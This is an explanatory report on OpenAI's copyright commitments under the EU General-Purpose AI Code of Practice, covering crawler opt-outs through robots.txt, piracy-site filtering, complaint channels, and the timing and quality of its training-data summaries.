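# OpenAI's copyright commitments under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

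## What did OpenAI promise when it signed the Code?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of these models, and the Code gives them a recognised way to show that they meet those duties. One of the Code's three chapters covers copyright. In it, signatories make promises about how they collect material from the web, keep their models from reproducing protected works, and handle complaints from rightsholders (owners of copyright or related rights, and the organisations that act for them).

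Following the Code, complying with the AI Act and avoiding copyright infringement are separate matters, and a provider such as OpenAI can do one without doing another.

### From the copyright exception to the Code

Training a language model involves copying a great deal of text, which normally requires the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material. Member states must allow people to copy "lawfully accessible works" for this purpose and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), rightsholders can opt out by expressly reserving the use of their works "in an appropriate manner", which for material on the open web can mean a machine-readable signal. The European Commission explained in *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*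 (2026) that a model provider then needs authorisation to mine those works.

Lawyers disagree about whether training a generative model is text and data mining. In 2025, the law firm Slaughter and May drew attention to a European Parliament report arguing that the exception for text and data mining does not cover such training. The question has since reached the EU's Court of Justice in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing indicated that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The opinion, which does not bind the Court, still examines the point and leans towards the view that the exception covers copies made for training.

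The AI Act builds on the opt-out. Point (c) of Article 53(1), set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires providers to adopt a policy for complying with EU law on copyright and related rights. The policy must in particular enable them to identify and obey opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Point (d) separately requires them to publish a summary of training content. The Code supplies the detail that the Act leaves out about what a copyright policy should contain. Article 53(4) lets providers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. Providers that do not follow an approved code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

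### OpenAI's signature and its reasons

On 11 July 2025, the day after the Code was published, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign. It was the second leading AI company to do so, after France's Mistral AI, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI's promise depended on the AI Board, on which the member states sit, formally approving the text. On 1 August the Commission confirmed the Code as a compliance tool and published the first list of signatories, which included OpenAI, as MLex reported in *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025).

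The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists no restriction on OpenAI's signature, so the whole copyright chapter applies to it. Other companies committed to less. Meta refused to join, and xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security (Kroet, 2025, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). xAI must therefore prove its compliance on copyright in some other way.

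OpenAI's announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, never mentions copyright. The company presented signing as a commitment to "capable, accessible, and secure AI models for Europeans" and a continuation of its existing safety work, such as its Preparedness Framework and the system cards it publishes with major models. Most of the announcement concerns data centres, education and start-up funds. OpenAI comes closest to discussing copyright when it asks the EU to assess how EU rules affect the supply of "AI's raw materials, including energy and training data".

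In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. In its questions and answers on the Code, it also promised that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Enforcement by fines would begin on 2 August 2026.

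### The five measures

The chapter distinguishes between what signatories "commit" to do and what they are merely "encouraged" to do, and much turns on which verb applies.

Under Measure 1.1, signatories commit to draw up, keep up to date and implement a copyright policy for all the general-purpose models they place on the EU market. They must describe the policy in a single document that incorporates the chapter's measures, and assign responsibility for it inside the organisation. They are encouraged but not required to publish a summary, so OpenAI could comply without showing its policy to any rightsholder.

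Measure 1.2 is meant to confine crawling to lawfully accessible material. Signatories commit not to circumvent technical protections such as paywalls. They also commit to exclude piracy sites from their crawling, but only those that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area (EEA) recognise, at the time of crawling, as "persistently and repeatedly infringing" on a commercial scale. An EU web page is to link to the official lists of these sites. A site that no European court or authority has recognised in this way falls outside the commitment, even if an American court has condemned it.

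Measure 1.3 covers opt-outs. Signatories commit to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, a text file that website owners use to tell named crawlers which pages they may fetch. The file cannot block a crawler that ignores it. The commitment applies to any crawlers a signatory uses, or has others use on its behalf, to gather data for mining and training. The Code does not mention GPTBot by name, the OpenAI crawler that collects pages for possible use in training.

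Signatories also commit to obey other machine-readable opt-out protocols if a European or international standards body has adopted them or if they have won general agreement in EU-level talks. Protocols agreed in talks must also be state of the art and widely used by rightsholders. Those talks have been slow. The European Commission ran a consultation until 9 January 2026 and planned to follow it with workshops and a published list of agreed protocols, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. In its later reply to Parliament, the Commission said the process was still under way. Meanwhile, a rightsholder can opt out in any manner the directive accepts, so a reservation may be legally valid even though the Code does not require signatories' crawlers to detect it.

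The same measure requires signatories to publish information about their crawlers and how they comply with opt-outs, and to give rightsholders a way to receive automatic notice of changes, such as a web feed. It encourages, but does not require, signatories to join discussions on new standards and, if they run a search engine, to ensure that opting out of training does not directly harm a site's place in the search index.

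Measure 1.4 covers model outputs. Signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against output that reproduces protected training content in an infringing way, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. The measure applies whether OpenAI puts a model into its own products or supplies it to another company under contract. Because the commitment is to take precautions, a single infringing answer from ChatGPT would not by itself prove a breach. However, the recitals tie proportionality to the size of the provider, so OpenAI has little claim to the allowances intended for start-ups.

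Under Measure 1.5, signatories commit to name a point of contact and to accept electronic complaints from rightsholders and their representatives. They must act on complaints diligently, without arbitrariness and "within a reasonable time", unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. The measure sets no specific deadline and no remedy. It covers complaints that a signatory has broken the chapter's commitments, not complaints of infringement as such.

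### How the wording changed

The final text differs in several places from the March 2025 draft. Peukert and Castets-Renard, the chair and vice-chair of the copyright section, introduced that draft in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Piracy sites | "Reasonable efforts" to exclude officially recognised piracy domains with no substantial legitimate use | Firm commitment to exclude officially recognised persistent commercial infringers |
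| Opt-out protocols other than robots.txt | "Best efforts" to identify and comply | Firm commitment to identify and comply |
| Datasets obtained from third parties | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether the crawlers behind them obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
| Infringing output | "Reasonable efforts" against memorisation that leads to repeated infringing output | Technical safeguards against infringing reproduction of training content |
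| Information on crawlers | "Reasonable measures", with publication as an example | Publication and update notices required |
| Complaints | A channel for lodging them | A channel, and a duty to act on them |

COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* gives a participant's account of the reasons. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights in copyright, had argued alongside rightsholders for a full commitment to all standardised opt-out protocols. The chair had long resisted this, arguing that robots.txt was the only international standard then available. The term "memorisation", which means that a model stores training text closely enough to reproduce it, was removed from the wording because it is a technical term with no legal definition.

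The measure on third-party datasets was removed after criticism from every group of stakeholders. It had required signatories only to make enquiries, and expressly did not require them to check individual works. Without it, a signatory that uses scraped text collected by someone else makes no promise under the Code about how that party gathered it. Copyright law still applies to such material, as Measure 1.3 makes clear.

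COMMUNIA also complained that the final version had abandoned "all public disclosure commitments". This is true of the policy summary but not of information about crawlers. The draft mentioned publishing that information only as an example, and the final version made it part of the commitment.

### What the signature leaves open

The Code's opening recitals state that "adherence to the Code does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". National courts, and ultimately the Court of Justice, interpret that law. Before a signatory does anything relevant to copyright in a member state, it remains responsible for checking that its policy fits that state's version of the rules, and it may be liable if it does not. OpenAI therefore cannot answer an infringement claim simply by pointing to its signature. A provider that breaches the Code does not automatically breach the AI Act either,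 because Article 53(4) lets providers prove compliance by other means.

### Too weak or too strict

Rightsholders criticized the text before and after the final changes. In March 2025 a broad coalition objected in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft* that "reasonable efforts" fell short of what the law requires, that robots.txt was the only opt-out method providers had to respect, and that the complaints procedure was "an empty gesture". The coalition concluded that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft." The Commission replied that the Code was a compromise and that it would judge the final draft when it came, as Meyer reported in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan* (2025).

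The final draft addressed the parts of that criticism about efforts and complaints. The coalition had also protested that the duty to check datasets was too weak, but the drafters deleted that duty instead of strengthening it. Forty organisations rejected the outcome in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), which calls the Code and the measures published with it a "missed opportunity" and a "betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". The statement does not discuss the measures individually, so it is hard to tell how much weight its signatories gave the July improvements.

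The technology industry thought the chapter had moved too far in the other direction. CCIA Europe, a trade association, argued in *AI Act* (2025) that the copyright section "has worsened", with "new disproportionate measures" on complaints, search engines and the development of new opt-out mechanisms that fall outside the Act's remit. The European Commission says the Code creates no obligations and only guides providers through their existing ones. This is formally correct, since nobody has to sign, but CCIA Europe has a point about complaints, because Article 53(1)(c) does not mention a complaints channel. Its objection on search engines is weaker, because that paragraph only encourages action and a similar one was already in the third draft.

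### OpenAI's own view of text-mining law

A few months earlier, when the British government was considering a copyright exception with an opt-out like the EU's, OpenAI had set out the rules it would prefer. It asked for a broad exception with no opt-out in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), dated 2 April and published with the full response it had filed in February. To qualify for the exception, developers would have to use lawfully obtained copies, not distribute those copies or put them to other uses, and take reasonable measures to prevent infringing output.

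OpenAI objected to the opt-out partly because, without clear technical standards, developers cannot tell which reservations are valid. Robots.txt works at the level of a website and cannot easily distinguish between files, while metadata attached to a work can disappear when someone reposts it. OpenAI also argued that if reserving rights became easy, most protected material might become unavailable, and only the richest companies could afford to train advanced models. It held that opt-outs "should only apply to future model training" because models "do not store works". Rightsholders contest that premise in the lawsuits.

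Some of this is compatible with the Code OpenAI later signed. Measures 1.2 and 1.4 resemble OpenAI's own conditions on lawful copies and infringing output. Measure 1.3 covers conduct during crawling and doesn't require removing works from models already trained. The disagreement is over the opt-out itself, which bound OpenAI in the EU whether or not it signed. By signing, OpenAI also accepted a recital in which signatories acknowledge that EU copyright is "based on prior consent save where an exception or limitation applies".

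## How does OpenAI treat opt-outs and piracy sites when it collects training data?

OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, automatically visits websites and copies their pages. OpenAI also trains on pages that other organisations have copied. A website owner can refuse GPTBot with two lines of text, but it is much less clear whether those lines affect copies that others already hold.

### Refusing GPTBot

Site owners put the refusal in their site's robots.txt file, which sits at a fixed address. A crawler that follows the protocol reads this file before it fetches other pages and looks for a group of rules under its own name. If it finds one, it follows only that group. Otherwise, it follows the general rules for all crawlers, which appear under an asterisk. When two rules cover the same page, the one with the longer matching path applies, so an owner can block a whole site but allow access to one folder.

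Search Engine World, a site for search marketers, suggests a file along these lines for a publisher that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but not in training data:

```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. OAI-SearchBot is OpenAI's search crawler, and OpenAI states on its crawler page that the two settings are independent. The page describes four programs.

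| Program | Why it fetches pages | Does it obey robots.txt? | Does OpenAI train on the pages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | To collect possible training material | Yes | Possibly |
| OAI-SearchBot | To show sites in ChatGPT's search results | Yes | Possibly, if the site allows GPTBot too |
| OAI-AdsBot | To check pages that advertisers submit | Yes, according to OpenAI's advice to advertisers | No |
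| ChatGPT-User | To answer a user's request | Rules "may not apply" | Not stated |

OpenAI has changed its entry for ChatGPT-User since signing the Code. Until 9 December 2025, OpenAI promised on its page that this program would follow robots.txt, as it did for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI then dropped the promise for ChatGPT-User on the grounds that a user starts each visit. PPC Land concluded that the program will ignore robots.txt, but OpenAI says only that the rules "may not apply".

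The change probably falls outside the Code, because Measure 1.3 covers only crawlers that gather data for mining and training. But OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the AI Act requires, says that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings. Neither the summary nor the crawler page says whether OpenAI first removes web text that ChatGPT-User has fetched into a conversation. If it does not, text from a page whose owner refused GPTBot could still reach the training data.

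OpenAI also says on its crawler page that if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, it may use a single crawl for both training and search. Pages that OAI-SearchBot collects can therefore be used for training, even though OpenAI names GPTBot as its only crawler in the GPT-6 Astra summary. If a site's owner has not refused GPTBot, its absence from the site's visitor records does not show that OpenAI is leaving the site out of training.

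OpenAI appears to keep its promise to notify rightsholders automatically of changes to its crawlers. Its crawler page has an RSS feed that sends updates to anyone who subscribes.

### Does GPTBot obey?

In the GPT-6 Astra summary, OpenAI describes its crawler as "designed to respect robots.txt instructions" and "not designed to circumvent captchas or paywalls". Its promises under the Code cover what the crawler does as well as how it is designed, so a crawler that got past a paywall because of a fault would still fit OpenAI's description but would be hard to reconcile with those promises. The "designed to" wording may only reflect lawyers' caution. OpenAI is more direct in its advice to advertisers, where it writes that its crawlers respect robots.txt and that crawling "will stop immediately" if the file forbids access.

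Website owners can check some of this themselves. A web server can log every visit, and OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that GPTBot uses, so owners can tell it from an impostor using its name. A visit from one of those addresses to a forbidden page, after GPTBot had had time to read the new rule, would be evidence that OpenAI was not honoring the opt-out. A log without such visits would suggest that GPTBot is staying away, but owners could not tell from it whether OpenAI had obtained the same pages from someone else or had trained on pages fetched by OAI-SearchBot.

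Surveys of robots.txt files show how many site owners opt out. PPC Land reported that 35.7% of the thousand most popular websites blocked GPTBot in August 2024, up from 5% when OpenAI introduced it in August 2023. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, put the share at about 38% of the sites it checked. The samples differ, so the figures do not establish a trend. They show how many owners rely on GPTBot to obey robots.txt, but they are not evidence that it does.

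General complaints about AI crawlers also don't show how OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, behaves. *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for a Commission consultation on copyright from Creative Commons, which publishes open licences for creative work, includes the phrase "No respect for existing tools (e.g. robots.txt)". Creative Commons names no company there and gives no measurements. A workshop report published by the IETF, the body that maintains the robots.txt standard, describes "considerable differences" in how AI crawlers treat the file, so other companies' crawlers are not a reliable guide to GPTBot's behaviour.

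### Old copies in Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies large parts of the web with its crawler, CCBot, and publishes the copies for anyone to use. OpenAI lists Common Crawl as a source of text for GPT-6 Astra. Of the sites IPTC checked, 41.3% refuse CCBot, slightly more than refuse GPTBot.

Suppose Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, copied a news site's articles into its archive in 2019. The site could not have blocked GPTBot then, because GPTBot did not exist yet. In 2024 the site adds two lines to its robots.txt file to block GPTBot. GPTBot stops fetching the site's pages, but the 2019 copies stay in Common Crawl's archive, which the site's robots.txt does not control. OpenAI then assembles the training data for a model it will release in 2026.

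OpenAI addresses this situation in one sentence of the summary, writing that for public web datasets it "takes steps to identify and apply" relevant opt-outs, including refusals of GPTBot, "where those signals are available" for the domains in a dataset. This could mean that OpenAI checks the site's current robots.txt, finds the 2024 refusal and drops the 2019 articles, or that it relies on the signals Common Crawl recorded with the pages. A robots.txt file from 2019 would not mention GPTBot, so the articles would stay in unless the site had refused all crawlers. The reference to domains fits a check of current files somewhat better, but OpenAI does not specify which date counts, and "takes steps" is not a promise that every refusal leads to removal.

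Checking current files would also miss some cases. If the newspaper had closed, its old domain might no longer have a file to check. If another site had reposted an article, that site's rules would apply to the copy. The owner might also have refused CCBot instead of GPTBot, believing that AI companies were getting its pages through CCBot. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it treats a refusal of CCBot as a "relevant" signal for pages already in the archive.

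The Code has no measure on third-party datasets, so it requires none of this filtering, but copyright law may require more. The publisher could argue that OpenAI makes a new copy of the 2019 articles whenever it builds a new training set, and that the 2024 opt-out forbids that copying. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that the opt-out came too late for those articles or that some other rule allowed the copying. OpenAI has already told the British government that opt-outs should apply only to future training, a position that would exclude models it trained before 2024.

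In the summary's section on crawled data, OpenAI names GPTBot and gives the collection period as "Approximately March 2013 – May 2026". But GPTBot dates from August 2023, and OpenAI from 2015. OpenAI therefore cannot have collected the earliest pages, and for about ten of the thirteen years no website could have refused GPTBot by name. The period most likely includes pages that others crawled, but OpenAI enters only "N/A" in the space for comments.

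The stated crawling period also differs between models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), dated five weeks before the GPT-6 Astra summary, describes the crawling in nearly the same words but gives the period as about 2018 to December 2025. OpenAI does not explain why GPT-6 Astra's crawled data starts about five years earlier.

The Code's crawling commitments cover only crawling done after a company signs. OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025, so they apply to less than a year of the thirteen-year collection behind GPT-6 Astra. For pages collected before then, rightsholders have to rely on copyright law and on the AI Act's requirement that OpenAI have a policy for complying with that law.

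A publisher cannot look up its own site in OpenAI's training-data summary, because OpenAI describes the most relevant domains only by category, such as "community and general-interest sites". The European Commission told Parliament in 2026 that summaries should list the top 10% of the domains a large provider has scraped.

### Piracy sites

The piracy commitment in Measure 1.2 depends on findings by European courts and authorities. In its GPT-6 Astra summary, however, OpenAI says it filtered the training data for infringing domains using the US Trade Representative's Notorious Markets list "as a signal". It reports the same practice for GPT-5.5.

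If a Danish court has recognised an e-book site as a persistent commercial infringer, the Code requires OpenAI to exclude the site from its crawling, whether or not it appears on the American Notorious Markets list. Under the method in the summary, OpenAI might not notice the site unless it was also on that list. The American list and European findings probably overlap for large international piracy sites. A small site that copies books in one European language seems more likely to be missed, since American trade officials have less reason to know of it. OpenAI may also exclude a site on the American list that no European authority has condemned.

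The phrase "as a signal" suggests that OpenAI takes a site's listing into account but does not automatically exclude every listed site. OpenAI also writes of filtering training data, while the Code requires it to exclude the sites from crawling. If the company crawls a piracy site and discards the pages afterwards, it has already made the copies that the measure was meant to prevent. It may also block such sites from being crawled and have left this out of a short form. Its full copyright policy, which it need not publish, might show whether it does.

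A European list was also available to OpenAI. The Commission's own *Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List* (2025), which includes online services, came out in May 2025, shortly before the Code. It is a staff working document, so it may not count as the official recognition that Measure 1.2 requires, and adding it might not have been enough to meet the measure. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* raised the question of whether only sites on the lists linked from the promised EU web page would count as piracy. The text of the measure suggests that the test is recognition by a court or authority, and that the page is meant to help companies find which sites have been recognised. OpenAI mentions neither the page nor any European list in the two summaries, so its published account does not show that it keeps this commitment.

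### Opt-outs beyond robots.txt

Only the person who runs a website can edit its robots.txt, so the file is little help to a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites. In a 2024 position paper for a workshop on AI crawling, OpenAI called robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because many creators do not control the sites where their content may appear. That same year, it announced an opt-out tool called Media Manager. Two years later, OpenAI mentions no such tool on its crawler page or in the parts of the training summaries that describe how it respects opt-outs. The only protocol it names there is robots.txt.

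Rightsholders use many opt-out methods besides robots.txt. IPTC recommends thirteen techniques to publishers. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* lists the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) and TDM·AI, both made specifically for the European opt-out, as well as broader systems that include an opt-out.

The Commission's talks on which of these protocols signatories must obey have run late. It extended its consultation by two weeks, to 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. The consultation covered seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* by the picture-agency association CEPIC. A workshop followed on 2 June. The Commission published a summary of it, which CEPIC called an important step in *European Commission Publishes Summary Report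 Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). But participants disagreed at the workshop too, and the Commission postponed the second one, according to de Champris (2026) in *Copyright & AI*, published on the blog of the technology trade association CCIA. In October, Creative Commons wrote that there was still "No agreed standard".

For now, OpenAI can probably rely on robots.txt alone without breaking Measure 1.3. The AI Act may require more, since a publisher that uses TDMRep could argue that the Act's call for "state-of-the-art technologies" applies even before the Commission's list exists.

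De Champris argues that none of the seven protocols is fit for purpose. French publishers developed TDMRep through a community group instead of a formal standards body, and, as OpenAI had also argued, opt-outs stored as metadata are easily lost. De Champris also objects that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, leaving AI developers underrepresented. This objection applies less to OpenAI, since SCL reported that the Commission would invite the Code's signatories by default.

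The point about lost metadata is harder to dismiss. Works "frequently circulate without accompanying metadata", according to a study on a possible EU registry of opt-outs, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The registry would use digital fingerprints, which identify a work from its content, so a photographer could register a picture once and AI companies could recognise copies of it on any site. But the registry would not decide who owns a work, so disputes over false or competing registrations would have to be settled elsewhere.

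AI companies have meanwhile agreed on a simpler signal among themselves. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* announced that the company would honour a shared instruction in robots.txt. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic announced their support at the same time. The instruction names a use instead of a crawler:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
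Disallow: /
```

This rule lets an owner refuse training by all participating companies at once. Microsoft will honour it from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to follow early that year (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). OpenAI has promised to do so only "in the coming months". Owners must add the rule themselves, because no existing instruction counts as the shared signal, not even one that refuses all crawlers (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). Until OpenAI honours the shared rule, owners still need the rule that names GPTBot, which OpenAI says it will keep respecting afterwards.

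A signal that refuses training itself could sensibly apply to old copies in Common Crawl as well as to new visits by a crawler. OpenAI has not said whether it will apply the signal to the old copies. The Code does not yet require OpenAI to honour the signal, because the proposal is one Anthropic engineer's submission and has no official status at the IETF (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, also described OpenAI's contributions to the IETF's work on AI preferences as "minimal", although the company spoke of its "continued participation". The Code only encourages such work. The new signal changes little for the photographer, because it too sits in a file that only the website's operator can edit.

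## What has OpenAI disclosed, and who checks it?

OpenAI has published summaries of its training data and a form for copyright complaints, but apparently not its copyright policy. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, has had the power to demand that policy, but neither the Code nor the AI Act gives rightsholders the same power.

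### The unpublished policy

The Code encourages OpenAI to publish a summary of its copyright policy but does not require it to. OpenAI does not appear to have published either the policy or a summary. Its help page *EU AI Act*, which collects the company's material on the law, covers training summaries, safety documents and complaints but does not include a copyright policy. OpenAI also omits the policy from the resources listed in *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe*, which range from model documentation to guidance on provenance.

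OpenAI has been more open about safety, publishing a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the Code. For copyright, the nearest equivalent is a box in each training summary where providers describe how they respect opt-outs. OpenAI fills it with three sentences, mostly about robots.txt, captchas and paywalls. It doesn't say there who is responsible for its copyright policy or how it prevents infringing output, although the full policy should cover both. Outsiders can check some of what OpenAI does, such as GPTBot's visits to their sites, but they can't compare it with the policy.

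### Complaints

A rightsholder who believes OpenAI has broken the copyright chapter can complain through the EU AI Act Reporting Form on OpenAI's help page. Customers use the same form to ask for model documentation and other help with the AI Act. OpenAI therefore has the electronic complaints channel that Measure 1.5 calls for.

OpenAI promises less on its help page than it did in the Code. The page says OpenAI will "acknowledge and review" a report and consider how the feedback might improve its processes. Measure 1.5 of the Code requires it to act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. If a publisher sent server logs showing that GPTBot had fetched pages it had been told to avoid, an acknowledgement and an internal review would satisfy the help page's wording, but the Code would require OpenAI to act on the complaint if it was well founded. The help page's wording may be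 boilerplate, since it also covers customer requests, and it doesn't release OpenAI from Measure 1.5.

Records of past complaints would be better evidence. OpenAI does not say on the page how many complaints it has received, upheld or rejected, and Measure 1.5 does not require it to.

Rightsholders may find it hard to take a complaint further. When enforcement began, the AI Office opened a tool through which any person or company can report providers of the AI systems it supervises, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the duties on copyright policies and training summaries apply to models, such as GPT-5.5, not to systems built on them, such as ChatGPT. Complaints about the duties on models go through a separate channel, which the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose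 AI models* (2026) describes as open to companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. That would probably include a newspaper that runs a chatbot on GPT-5.5 but exclude a novelist.

Both channels require complainants to identify themselves so that the Commission can assess their standing, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A third channel accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to a provider. Rightsholders can still write to the AI Office informally.

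### A separate duty to publish a training summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, whether or not it has signed the Code. This requirement is separate from the Code's copyright chapter, though news reports often mention the summaries alongside the Commission's questions about copyright. OpenAI could keep all five copyright measures and still break the Act by publishing no summary. Even a perfect summary would not fulfil its commitments under the Code.

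The Act's recitals describe the summary as a way to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests exercise their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The Commission published a template for the summary on 24 July 2025. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". Providers use it to identify the model, give rough amounts of data, describe their sources, and explain how they handle opt-outs and illegal content. They must complete it before they place the model on the EU market, according to the Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025).

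### Late summaries

The duty to publish a summary of training data has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later without one. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes the only sentence about training data in the model's system card. That sentence mentions public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers.

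In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for public summaries of training content and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They report that OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv it was working on understanding the requirements. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI had still not published a summary.

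They also argued there that well-funded companies could surely do what small open-source teams had already done. The argument is persuasive about the effort required, but some small developers have less to disclose. Bria AI, for example, trains its image models only on licensed data.

OpenAI's summaries began to appear in late July 2026. The dates below for GPT-5 come from Open Future's reporting, and those for GPT-5.6 Luna come from AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026). The other dates come from OpenAI's own documents, including its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026).

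| Model | Released | Date of summary | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | None at release | |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 33 weeks late |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 14 weeks late |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 2 weeks late |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 1 day early |

The dates show when each summary was last updated, but OpenAI labels its summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as version 1, so these are probably the originals. The three late summaries date from the eleven days before 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty to publish them. OpenAI seems to have treated the start of enforcement as its deadline, although the duty had already applied for a year. The Commission had promised signatories leniency during that year over their commitments in the Code,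 but the duty to publish a summary comes from the Act.

### Categories instead of domain names

A large provider must list the 10% of domains from which it scraped the most content, according to Pinsent Masons' report of the template's instructions. If OpenAI had crawled ten million domains, for example, it would have to name one million. A newspaper could then search the list for its own site, but a photographer with a small website would be less likely to find theirs.

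OpenAI gives only categories of site, in exactly the same words for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, although the crawling periods differ.

OpenAI does not explain in the summaries why it names no domains, and it enters "N/A" under additional comments on crawling. It might cite trade secrets, which the Commission says the duty takes into account, or the label on the box, which specifies a "summary" of the most relevant domain names. The scope of the instruction also caused some confusion, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, but that is a poor reason to name no domains.

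Open Future rejects the trade-secrets argument. It suspects that all the big developers train on roughly the same public data, so their lists would be nearly identical and reveal nothing to competitors. Nobody can test this until several developers publish their lists. If it is true, policymakers would learn little from the lists about how companies differ, but a publisher could still check whether its site was included.

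The Commission also recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, how they have used works from particular domains. This is voluntary, and OpenAI does not offer it on its help page.

OpenAI is vague about other sources too. It says it used text from Common Crawl but not which of the archive's dated releases, so rightsholders cannot check whether those releases contain their pages. When asked whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, it ticks "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No", and explains that its partnerships may include the right to display content to users, access to non-public archives, or both. Readers cannot tell from this which publishers' work, if any, OpenAI has licensed for training.

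### How the summaries compare

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries with a method that Blankvoort and colleagues developed. The method has 242 checks, each for one piece of information, such as the provider's name. An evaluator gives 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiplies that score by a weight for the check's importance. A second person verifies the scores.

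The Lab combines the checks into two percentages, one for transparency and one for usefulness, and converts them into letter grades. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score covers accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to capture whether people can act on what they read.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives all six OpenAI summaries it has graded so far a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The table compares one of them with a selection of other providers' summaries.

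| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

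OpenAI's grade is similar to those of its large competitors and much lower than those of the best small developers. Signing the Code seems to make little difference to the grades. Meta refused to sign and xAI did not sign the copyright chapter, yet both scored close to OpenAI.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.6 Luna scored 67.76% for transparency and 47.52% for usefulness overall. For usefulness, the section on crawled data scored 24.1% and the section on public datasets only 7.69%. Rightsholders would most need these two sections. The Lab attributes the lost points mainly to "high-level information where more detailed information is encouraged".

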